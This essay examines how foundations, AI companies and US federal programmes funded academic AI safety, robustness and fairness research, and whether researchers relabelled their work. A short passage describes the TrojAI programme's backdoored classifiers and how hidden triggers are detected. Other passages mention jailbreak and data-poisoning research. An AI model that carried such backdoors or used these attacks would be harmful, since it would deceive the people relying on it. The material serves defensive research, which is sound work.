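Of the 16 professors using the cluster whose posts appeared on its web page in September 2025, 12 worked at US universities. In papers listed there, Berkeley researchers used the cluster to detect Android malware and vulnerable computer code. Bo Li, Dawn Song and others used it to assess the trustworthiness of GPT models, including their privacy and fairness, two subjects outside the scope of the 2021 agenda. Another team found an automatic way to jailbreak chatbots.

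The malware project shows that relabelling can be hard to recognise. Computer security researchers had used machine learning to detect malware for years before the agenda included this work in systemic safety. The Center was applying the safety label to an older subject, but that does not show whether the researchers used the label themselves.

### Did the recruits come to share the concern?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gave academics an opportunity to state a belief directly. It declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included several US professors known for work on robustness, privacy or computer security:

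- Dawn Song of Berkeley, whom the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* described as the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy.
- Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley and Cihang Xie of UC Santa Cruz, who had both worked on defences against adversarial examples.
- Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who studies how models can recognise unfamiliar inputs.
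- Norman Sadeh, co-director of a privacy engineering programme at Carnegie Mellon.
- Giovanni Vigna, a computer security researcher at UC Santa Barbara.

These signatures are good evidence that concern about extinction had spread beyond the separate safety community described earlier, but weaker evidence that the Center's recruitment spread it. Steinhardt co-wrote both "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the 2021 agenda, so he was one of the recruiters. Song had written papers with Hendrycks before the agenda appeared. The statement also came out six months after ChatGPT, which gave academics a reason to change their minds whether or not they had heard of the Center. Signing one sentence is also easy and doesn't commit anyone to a new line of research.

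A later paper suggests that some academics had at least stopped objecting to the vocabulary. *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 and listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* page, includes Hendrycks, Song, Bo Li, Sharon Li and Xie among its authors. Four years earlier, Hendrycks had kept "AGI" out of a paper because he feared it would put off such readers. But people can define AGI without believing it will kill people, and the term was commonplace by 2025.

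The published research suggests the opposite, since hardly any of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's international count were mainly about the topics closest to catastrophic risk. This might not have disappointed Hendrycks. In the Alignment Newsletter he argued that safety depends on many small improvements, which a few committed people "with the purest intentions" could not produce alone. By this reasoning, a better defence against adversarial examples is useful even if its inventor thinks talk of extinction is silly. The strategy could therefore succeed without changing researchers' beliefs, but it would fail if they took the label and the free computing and kept working on the same things.

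Probably all of this happened to some degree. A handful of prominent US professors publicly endorsed the concern, while a larger group used the Center's resources for research ranging from jailbreaks to ordinary computer security. The Center's published survey results cover how useful the cluster was but not what its users believe about extinction, so they don't show how many were persuaded.

### Was the framing candid?

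A professor who started working on the 2021 agenda and then came across the newsletter might feel misled. Hendrycks had given safety readers a fuller set of reasons than he gave academics, because he expected many academics to dismiss the fuller set. People who lend their reputation to a cause are entitled to know what it is. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that much AI safety research is motivated by reducing existential risk. They cited *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which had mostly left readers to infer that motivation.

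In his defence, Hendrycks argued that researchers are best introduced to unfamiliar risks through familiar ones. He said that if the field would not deal with existing dangers, it would be even harder to persuade it to deal with unprecedented ones. The reasons in the paper were also true. Attackers do evade malware detectors, and a robustness researcher could accept that argument without accepting any other.

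The larger motive was not much of a secret either. The newsletter was public, and an appendix to the paper scored each problem partly by whether progress on it would reduce the risk of "permanent catastrophes". The appendix also proposed building up a force of people ready to make advanced systems safe. Academics can fairly object that the paper played down a reason that mattered a great deal to its lead author, but calling it deceptive would be too strong.

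Hendrycks expected that introducing familiar problems first would prepare researchers for unfamiliar ones. It is hard to tell whether he was right, because ChatGPT arrived a year later and made powerful AI widely familiar.

### The Center's academic programmes up to 2026

Machine learning is still far from Hendrycks's target of having one third of researchers work on safety. In the LessWrong count, safety made up less than a tenth of papers in 2026. The count measures papers rather than researchers, but the gap is too wide for that difference to matter much.

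In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety still listed the cluster, SafeBench, the ML safety course and the student scholarships as active. By September 2025, however, the cluster had stopped accepting new outside users unless they held AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences.

The Center for AI Safety has also recruited from other disciplines. In 2023 it hosted a dozen philosophers for seven months, and their fellowship led to more than 25 papers and a special issue of a journal. It followed in 2026 with a three-month fellowship in San Francisco for economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations. Applicants did not need to have done research on AI, and the programme offered them "institutional space to pivot research agendas toward AI". The announcement opens with the distribution of power and wealth, public oversight of AI developers, and competition between states, all of which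 such scholars already study.

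## Grants from foundations and AI companies

The Center for AI Safety mainly offered academics prizes, courses and computing. Professors also need money to pay people, especially doctoral students, and a few foundations and AI companies have offered it to those who work on safety. One foundation was funding adversarial robustness research as AI safety work well before ChatGPT.

### How a private grant works

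US federal agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) usually ask outside academics to review proposals, and a decision can take six months or more. Private funders set their own rules. They may give a grant, with agreed tasks and reports, or a gift, which leaves the professor freer to change plans.

OpenAI generally planned to give universities money as gifts under its 2023 grant programme. According to its *Indirect costs / overhead policy*, the company aimed to pay within a month of preliminary approval. In return, it wanted a brief quarterly email, a final write-up and public results. Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, also usually makes gifts. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for proposals that Schmidt Sciences manages, Schmidt Sciences pays for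 large projects one year at a time and does not guarantee the later years. That is awkward for a professor who has promised a student several years of support, though Schmidt Sciences can pay more up front if a university's rules require it.

Private funders also rely more on their own staff to choose projects. At Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, a staff member investigates each proposal. Schmidt Sciences uses both staff and outside reviewers.

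The biggest financial difference is overhead, which universities add to a project's direct costs to pay for buildings and administration. The rate on federal grants is typically above 50 percent. Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits overhead to 10 percent for universities, and OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences have the same limit. Low rates are common outside AI too. Carnegie Mellon University lists 20 percent for the Ford Foundation, 10 percent for part of the Gates Foundation and zero for some smaller donors.

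Overhead affects how many students a grant can support. Suppose a doctoral student costs $50,000 a year, roughly the figure implied by Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*, based on about $1 million for four students over five years. If a professor receives $330,000 and spends everything left after overhead on students, a 10 percent rate leaves 330,000 / 1.10 = $300,000, enough for two students for three years. A 55 percent rate leaves 330,000 / 1.55, or about $213,000.

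A federal award on a similar subject was smaller. The National Science Foundation gave Yue Xing of Michigan State University $180,000 over three years, starting in August 2025, for *Statistical Understanding of Adversarial Training in Neural Networks*.

| Award | Overhead rate | Left for students | PhD-student years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $330,000, private | 10% | $300,000 | 6.0 |
| $330,000, federal | 55% | $213,000 | 4.3 |
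| $180,000, federal (Xing's award, at an assumed rate) | 55% | $116,000 | 2.3 |

The table somewhat exaggerates the gap, because universities generally can't charge federal overhead on tuition. The university doesn't really save money with the private grant, because it has to pay for its buildings out of some other budget, but the professor gets more students.

### Robustness grants before ChatGPT

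Open Philanthropy supported academic work on AI risk years before chatbots became popular. It first funded Percy Liang of Stanford in 2017, and Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* records a further $1.5 million, partly to build "a pipeline for younger researchers". Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* reports that Jacob Steinhardt received $1.11 million in December 2019 for students to work on robustness and other topics.

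Around 2021 Open Philanthropy made a series of grants specifically for adversarial robustness and described them in nearly identical words. Open Philanthropy's *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research* describes the grant to Cihang Xie as supporting robustness research "as a means to improve AI safety". *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, published by Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation, Good Ventures, uses the same phrase for Robin Jia's grant. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* dates another of the grants to August 2021.

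| Recipient | University | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | University of Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
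| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |

These eight grants come to about $3.4 million. By the reckoning above, Madry's alone could have paid for 26 student-years.

The grants came before the AI safety label was common, and Open Philanthropy attached the label to them. Madry had turned to adversarial examples soon after joining MIT, according to MIT News, and Robohub, a robotics news site, described him as a leader of an MIT initiative called Trustworthy AI. Staff at several of the universities reviewed Open Philanthropy's descriptions before publication and could have objected to the phrase, but that doesn't show that the professors were using it themselves.

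Open Philanthropy dropped the phrase in later grants. It gave Xie another $114,000 for two graduate students and gave Raghunathan, by then a professor at Carnegie Mellon, $343,235 for work on adversarial examples. It described both grants simply as robustness research, although it still filed them under risks from advanced AI. These grants encouraged relabelling only mildly, if at all.

### What applicants had to argue

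Open Philanthropy issued an open call for alignment proposals in late 2021. A draft of the call, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, offered up to $750,000 over two years for work on measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Adversarial robustness was not one of the four directions.

On its application form, Open Philanthropy required applicants to explain how their research, if successful, would help avoid particular alignment failures or otherwise make AI systems less likely to seek power and leave people with little or no control over the future. It wanted them to spend most of the proposal on the research itself, but said it would examine this argument critically. In the same year, by contrast, Hendrycks kept language about such risks to a minimum in a paper for academics.

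Many academics applied anyway. Open Philanthropy awarded $15.7 million and named 23 recipients, 20 of them at US institutions. David Bau of Northeastern University and Surya Ganguli of Stanford received money for interpretability, and David Blei of Columbia for truthful and honest AI. These researchers had to write an argument about loss of control, but they could have done so without believing it.

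In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* announced about $40 million for 21 research areas. The first group, "adversarial machine learning", included jailbreaks, backdoors and alternatives to adversarial training, all marked as favourites. The systems under attack were now language models rather than image classifiers. Robustness researchers could apply with familiar methods, but a proposal on small pixel changes would probably have looked out of place.

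Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had "barely thought about" the topics, and noted that many researchers had already switched into safety. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could include start-up money for new professors. The first step took only 300 words. A reply was due within two weeks and a final decision within about two months. Open Philanthropy also warned applicants that "we may ask you to connect your proposal to these motivations". The motivations were its concern that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them.

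### From professors to new organisations

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025 and has since expanded quickly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, puts its funding for technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects the figure to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* put its total giving on AI risk through about early 2025 at a little over $450 million.

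Most of the large grants that Coefficient Giving highlights went to organisations outside universities. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million for Redwood Research; and $68 million for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Coefficient Giving also gave $10 million to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

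Coefficient Giving has also moved some of its effort away from open calls. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, it told applicants that staff would spend more time looking for gaps to fill themselves. It followed in September with *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious safety initiatives. A professor can apply, but starting an organisation is a bigger commitment than adding two students to a lab.

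Some of the foundation's money reaches academics through other groups. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, used a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant to support academics and independent researchers. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page, it would consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, which must have made the money hard to get for anyone without contacts in the field.

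### Schmidt Sciences and the FTX Future Fund

Schmidt Sciences launched an "AI Safety Science" programme in February 2025. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects, with an average grant of about $370,000. The recipients included Kolter and Princeton's Arvind Narayanan, who is best known to the public for *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of exaggerated claims about AI. His grant shows that researchers who take safety money don't necessarily fear superintelligence.

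Schmidt Sciences later renamed the programme "Science of Trustworthy AI", which brought back the older label but hardly changed the subject. Its 2026 call offered up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in another. The first aim was to explain and predict misalignment in frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones. Reviewers would look for "a plausible argument for why this will meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI systems". Counting labels would therefore show a shift from safety to trustworthiness, even though applicants had to make much the same case as in the alignment calls.

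The FTX Future Fund was a much shorter-lived source of money. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and colleagues launched it in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. It planned to follow Open Philanthropy's 10 percent limit on overhead. FTX went bankrupt that November, less than three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. The fund may have helped some early projects, but it can't have paid for the growth that followed ChatGPT's release.

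### Cash from AI companies

OpenAI made its most direct appeal to academics in December 2023, when it partnered with Eric Schmidt to offer $10 million in *Superalignment Fast Grants* for research on keeping superhuman AI systems safe. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. The total is three times the yearly cost per student assumed above.

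OpenAI stated that "no prior experience working on alignment is required" and that it was actively looking for people who wanted to work on alignment for the first time. It promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline. It listed adversarial robustness among the suitable topics, though behind interpretability and the oversight of systems more capable than their supervisors. On the application page, OpenAI called the subject "AGI alignment", a term that Hendrycks had avoided two years earlier, and described it as "a solvable machine learning problem". Madry, who received the most money in Open Philanthropy's robustness round, contributed to OpenAI's announcement.

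The AI Safety Fund, also started in late 2023, drew money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, through their association, the Frontier Model Forum, and from philanthropic donors such as Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to the launch text, reproduced in AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), the fund would provide over $10 million for independent researchers at "academic institutions, research institutions, and startups".

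Universities received only part of this money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the second round, in which 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals shared more than $5 million. Three of the grants went to US universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State and the University of Illinois. The projects were mostly about biological and cyber risks, AI agents and oversight. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum, which is the companies' own association, took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

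In 2026 companies mostly contributed to joint programmes. The Cooperative AI Foundation ran a funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and a British government research agency, offering up to $1 million for research on risks from many interacting AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute expanded its Alignment Project to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced 60 grantees. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the project. These programmes are international, so their totals are a poor guide to how much US professors receive.

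### Whether recipients changed their research

Most of the robustness funding seems to have gone to people already working on robustness. Madry and Xie certainly were, and Open Philanthropy funded them to do more of it. Kolter also stayed close to the subject. When he joined the Schmidt programme in 2025, he was already on OpenAI's board, and he told Carnegie Mellon University that he would study the challenges "underlying AI safety and robustness".

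Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois is a better example of a change in topic. He had worked with Steinhardt and others on robustness to unforeseen attacks, and Open Philanthropy reimbursed $2,351 in technology costs for that work. He then received money from the 2021 alignment call for work on human feedback. By 2025, Schmidt Sciences was paying him to test whether AI agents could carry out complex cyberattacks (Adams 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety Science Program*). His colleague Bo Li, who had earlier assessed the trustworthiness of GPT models, was building an environment for automated red-teaming of AI systems and agents.

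In both cases, researchers seem to have shifted their work towards newer AI systems. This doesn't show that the grants caused the shift, since agents that could attempt a serious cyberattack barely existed in 2021, and researchers who study attacks would have wanted to test them even without the grants.

Grants can also attract researchers whose work is further from AI safety. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington, known for research on bias in language technology, received $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences to study motivated reasoning in language models, the tendency to reason towards a preferred conclusion. The Tech Policy Lab (2026), which Caliskan co-directs, described the goal in terms that would appeal to at least three fields, as reasoning that is more accurate, transparent, fair "and aligned with safety objectives".

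The abstract of Xing's National Science Foundation award on adversarial training presents the project as a way to improve the reliability and trustworthiness of AI. One award proves little, but it fits the idea that researchers choose among several true descriptions of similar work depending on who funds it.

### Do the funders set the agenda?

Funders try to influence what researchers study. In 2025, Open Philanthropy marked its favourite topics and discouraged others, and it admitted that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Evaluators' preferences matter a great deal when a couple of people can approve a grant. Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, also approaches researchers directly. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice for a training placement, the work includes talking to potential grantees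 "to pitch them on important neglected work".

Grant programmes can also exclude subjects. The University at Albany, in *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI*, tells its researchers that the 2026 call is not for "policy, ethics-only, or general AI applications". Some fairness researchers object that safety funding favours other people's problems.

The figures until 2025 largely support the objection that the sums were too small to steer a field. The eight robustness grants, Open Philanthropy's 2021 and 2025 calls, the Fast Grants, the AI Safety Fund and the first Schmidt programme come to about $89 million, or roughly $18 million a year from 2021 to 2025, and some of that went to nonprofits and to other countries. The NSF alone says it spends more than $700 million a year on AI research, and Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million for a federal safety programme. The LessWrong count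 also supports the objection, since most of the additional safety papers had no detected link to established safety organisations or funders.

But most federal AI money is for other subjects, and professors don't compare a grant with the national budget. Funding two extra students for three years can change what a small lab does, and those students may later start their own labs. The comparison with NSF funding is also getting out of date. Coefficient Giving's safety programme, at more than $1 billion a year, is now larger than that NSF figure, even if little of the money reaches universities.

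There are also fewer independent funders than programmes. Eric Schmidt or his organisation contributed to OpenAI's Fast Grants, the AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project and the 2026 multi-agent call, as well as his own programme. An academic turned down by one of these programmes could apply to another partly funded from the same source.

Much of this wealth also depends on the success of AI companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) wrote that a possible $40 billion a year in future giving depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily invested in AI too, and asked how much safety funding would survive if AI companies' value crashed.

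## Federal research programmes up to 2024

Open Philanthropy's $5 million grant to the NSF went to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), a programme that began in 2023. By then, federal agencies had been paying US academics for years to work on robustness, backdoors and fairness, mostly under names other than AI safety.

### Robustness and backdoors as defence problems

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, opened a four-year programme on adversarial attacks in February 2019. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception* (GARD, 2019), DARPA complained that most defences stopped only particular attacks and that the field was growing pessimistic. It wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against whole classes of attack, and more realistic tests. Teams had to protect systems that handle images and either audio or video. The tests would vary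 the attacker's knowledge and the defender's time and computing power, and could include physical attacks such as stickers on a street sign.

DARPA used the terms "deception", "robustness" and "defensible AI". Georgia Tech and Intel won a multimillion-dollar award to protect object detectors, which find and label objects in images. Intel, the prime contractor, presented the project as cybersecurity.

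IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, issued its own call in May 2019 for TrojAI, a programme on backdoors. The *TrojAI* page gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An enemy who tampered with its training could make it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian, while it worked normally on everyone else. The research teams received finished models and had to work out which contained a backdoor.

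*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to detect hidden behaviour in a model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up the model. It is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew. Companies and research institutes led the teams, which included academics from Purdue, Boston University, UC San Diego and other universities.

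TrojAI began in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model whose weights researchers could obtain, and the TrojAI teams started looking for backdoors in large language models too. The programme kept its name, and Reese and colleagues still mostly call the subject "AI security". They mention AI safety only occasionally, for instance when they suggest that the same methods could help fix flaws a model has picked up by accident, such as associating cows with grass. The Center for AI Safety's 2022 competition on finding backdoors addressed much the same problem, but it was part of the center's campaign for ML safety.

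### Fairness research with Amazon

The NSF and Amazon started a joint programme on fairness in AI in 2019. Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) reported that each intended to contribute about $10 million over three years. Amazon had no part in choosing the grant winners, but according to AIwire (2019), critics still worried that Amazon and other big technology companies were gaining too much influence over what counted as fair AI.

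In its 2021 call, NSF offered $7.6 million for 10 to 12 projects, each worth between $600,000 and $1 million. The stated goal was "trustworthy AI systems that are readily accepted", and the topics included transparency, accountability and bias. NSF also invited proofs that certain fairness criteria conflict, like the one Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2016. The last round of awards, announced in 2022, gave 13 projects up to $9.5 million in total. These included a project at Bowling Green State University on the risk scores that juvenile courts use, and one at the University of Pennsylvania on the trade-offs that fairness is supposed to require.

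In the same 2021 call, NSF advised researchers whose proposals centred on differential privacy to try its Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace programme instead. Privacy researchers could therefore apply for NSF funding under "secure" and "trustworthy", and fairness researchers under "fairness" and "trustworthy".

### The terms of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The National Science Foundation (NSF) opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) programme on 27 February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine learning component, such as a self-driving car or a tool that helps doctors make a diagnosis. NSF set aside $20 million for two rounds of awards (*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Open Philanthropy's grant was $5 million, equal to a quarter of the planned total.

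"Foundation" projects could cost up to $800,000 and last three years, and "Synergy" projects could cost up to $1.5 million and last four. Each round had room for five Foundation projects and four Synergy projects. If every project had asked for the maximum, a round would have cost $10 million, which was the yearly budget.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were named partners, but the NSF ran the reviews and made the decisions. Staff from the two foundations could observe the process and read the proposals and anonymised reviews. They had less formal power over these awards than over Open Philanthropy's own grants, though they may well have influenced the terms of the call for proposals.

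Under those terms, applicants had to write about safety. NSF told them to begin their titles with "SLES:" and to include four sections, "Components", "Rationale", "Safety Plan" and "Validation". It would return without review any proposal missing one of these sections. In the Safety Plan, applicants had to state the conditions under which their system would be safe and describe a method for checking how safe it was. They also had to explain how they would test that method, and applicants for larger grants had to include an experiment on a real system.

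The NSF also refused to fund work that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance. A more accurate vision system might prevent some car crashes, but greater accuracy was not enough to qualify. Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked for much the same restriction a year earlier. Other parts of the call also resemble the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues, including its emphasis on extreme events and on monitoring for anomalous behaviour. One of the failures listed in the call, "competently achieving unintended objectives", is a fair description of misalignment. These similarities don't prove that the NSF borrowed from Hendrycks.

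### Why adversarial researchers were left out

In its last exclusion, NSF wrote, "Research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope." Adversarial robustness was part of the 2021 agenda, and Open Philanthropy had funded it as AI safety work, but the federal safety programme that the foundation was now supporting excluded it.

The most likely reason for the exclusion is that other programmes already covered the work. The NSF had one for secure computing, and DARPA and IARPA were funding work on attacks. This is a guess, because the NSF did not explain the exclusion in the call.

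Under these rules, a researcher could apply to study cars that misread street signs in fog, but not cars that misread signs because somebody had put stickers on them. In practice the line was less clear than that. Some researchers try to prove "local robustness", which means that no small change to an input x alters the output of a network f:

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x)

Here x′ is the altered input and ε is the largest change allowed. The proof holds whether a dirty lens or an attacker causes the change. A robustness researcher with such a method could perhaps have applied by leaving the attacker out of the proposal, but one who specialised in breaking defences had little to offer.

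The call suited control theorists much better. They study how to keep machines such as aircraft and robots within set limits, and they often define safety as a set S of acceptable states. If x(t) is the state of the machine at time t, they try to prove that

if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ 0

For a drone indoors, S might contain every position below the ceiling. The proof becomes much harder when a neural network steers the drone by camera, because it is hard to predict what the network will do in unfamiliar conditions. The NSF had described a very similar problem. The call also suited specialists in formal verification, who use mathematics to check that a system meets a precise specification.

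A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of the ceiling. The NSF did not exclude language models. It accepted experimental evidence as well as proofs, and it invited work on the internal logic of trained models. But researchers who studied chatbots first had to define safe behaviour precisely, whereas many control theorists already had a definition.

### The projects that won

The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, two more than planned, or about $990,000 each. The University of Pennsylvania had reported its awards by December 2023. The table groups the projects based on NSF's published summaries.

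| Main subject | Projects | Lead or partner universities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power systems and other autonomous systems | 6 | Princeton; Virginia Tech and Berkeley; Illinois and South Carolina; Pennsylvania and Berkeley; Virginia; Nebraska–Lincoln and Augusta |
| Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees | 2 | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin–Madison |
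| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |

Only the Harvard summary mentions ChatGPT. The Harvard team planned to develop checks and fail-safes for generative AI, with theoretical assurances that a system would not stray from its intended behaviour. The team from UCLA and Illinois proposed to verify and enforce safety constraints on systems that generate sequences. It also hoped to align AI with human values and to prevent bias and discrimination, which brought a little of the fairness agenda into the programme.

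The other projects were closer to engineering. The Virginia team set out to find rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, and then improve the software. The Princeton team wanted a supervisor that would watch a robot and step in when necessary. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes plans for a new "temporal logic", a formal language for requirements that must hold over time, such as a car never exceeding the speed limit.

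Awards from the second round started in October 2024. One went to Tianyi Zhang of Purdue to test and repair autonomous-vehicle software in near-collisions, according to CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems. Another went to a project that included Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, an aerospace engineer at Georgia Tech, who planned to combine methods that use a mathematical model of a system with methods that learn without one.

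The NSF did fund research on language models outside SLES. It gave Northeastern University $9 million, almost as much as the whole first round of SLES, for a platform that lets researchers examine the internal computations of large models. The NSF described this as research on how language models work and affect society. Excluding adversaries wasn't a general federal policy either. Drexel University's *Drexel Researchers Selected for Federal AI Research Pilot Program* lists resistance to adversarial attacks among the first topics of an NSF-supported pilot, alongside privacy, interpretability and compliance with "safety guarantees".

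### More money for "trustworthy"

The NSF was also spending heavily on "trustworthy" AI. In 2023 it announced $140 million for seven research institutes, including the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland and partly funded by NIST. The institutes received an average of $20 million each, as much as the NSF planned to spend on all of SLES.

According to NSF, TRAILS would pay attention to ethics, human rights and communities whose voices had been marginalised in mainstream AI. Its researchers would involve people in designing the systems that affect them, an approach called participatory design. They would also study what trust in AI looks like and which policies could sustain it. This agenda is much closer to AI ethics than anything in SLES.

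The NSF and several philanthropic partners put more than $18 million into a separate programme for the "responsible" design of technology. The NSF invited teams to study ethical, legal and social questions and offered the more advanced ones up to $1.5 million over three years, the same maximum as a large SLES project. A US professor who wanted federal money in 2023 therefore had no general reason to switch to the word "safety". The better term depended on the subject, and for fairness researchers it was probably still "trustworthy".

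### How much SLES changed

The NSF could affect how people described their work. Vamvoudakis's abstract, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats parts of the call almost word for word. The NSF had asked for systems "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence", and Vamvoudakis promises them. The abstract also copies, with small changes, a long sentence about the limits of testing a model on a fixed set of examples. Its methods are control theory, formal methods and the coordination of several autonomous machines. CPS-VO lists control theory and "safe/assured autonomy" among Vamvoudakis's existing specialities.

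Zhang borrowed less language than some other researchers, starting the abstract with accidents involving autonomous vehicles and making the case in original wording. Some of the publicity came from universities rather than researchers. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, introduced a Pennsylvania project on reinforcement learning by mentioning the release of ChatGPT, although the project was about guarantees for learning systems such as robots.

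The research seems to have changed less than the way it was described. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for SLES researchers, places most of them in control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machines). Tucker reported that the project leader at Illinois was a professor of mechanical science and engineering, and that one of her partners had been a postdoc in her lab. Such researchers are unlikely to have taken up autonomous systems because of one call for proposals with a three-month deadline.

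Engineers had been using "safety" for collisions and crashes long before the NSF conceived SLES, so it would also be a little unfair to call this relabelling. SLES then brought their work under a programme that an AI risk funder was helping to pay for. An outsider counting grants with "safe" in the title would see a new federal commitment to AI safety, though most of the projects would have little to do with chatbots or loss of human control. ETO's broad definition of AI safety would probably include much of the resulting research, whereas Silva and Oduro's narrow one would exclude most of it.

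The strongest evidence that SLES changed how researchers worked, not only the terms they used, is its rules. Applicants had to specify what safety meant, say when their guarantees would fail, and test those guarantees. A control theorist who had previously stopped at a proof might have had to build something. But the published awards show only what the winners promised, and the NSF may have picked people who already worked this way.

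SLES may have had more effect by bringing people together. In February 2025, Penn Engineering's Center for Trustworthy AI hosted a meeting of SLES researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, and the organisers also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing. The participants discussed jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and *Science of Safe AI* includes "safety with respect to adversaries" as one of three kinds of safety.

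## Compute limits and access to company models

None of the grants described so far would pay for training a leading AI model. After 2022, academics who wanted to work on chatbots mostly had to study models that companies had trained. They could attack, test or adapt these models, or examine their internal workings, and researchers in robustness and interpretability already knew how to do much of this.

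### What it costs to train, adapt and test a model

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) compared annual spending on all computing research at 146 leading US research universities. The median was $6.1 million in states that get special federal help to compete for research money, and $14.9 million elsewhere. The cost of training Grok 4 equals about 33 years of spending at the higher median.

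The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs of models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments that showed which ideas were worth a large run. A university that raised $490 million would still have to do those experiments or guess their results.

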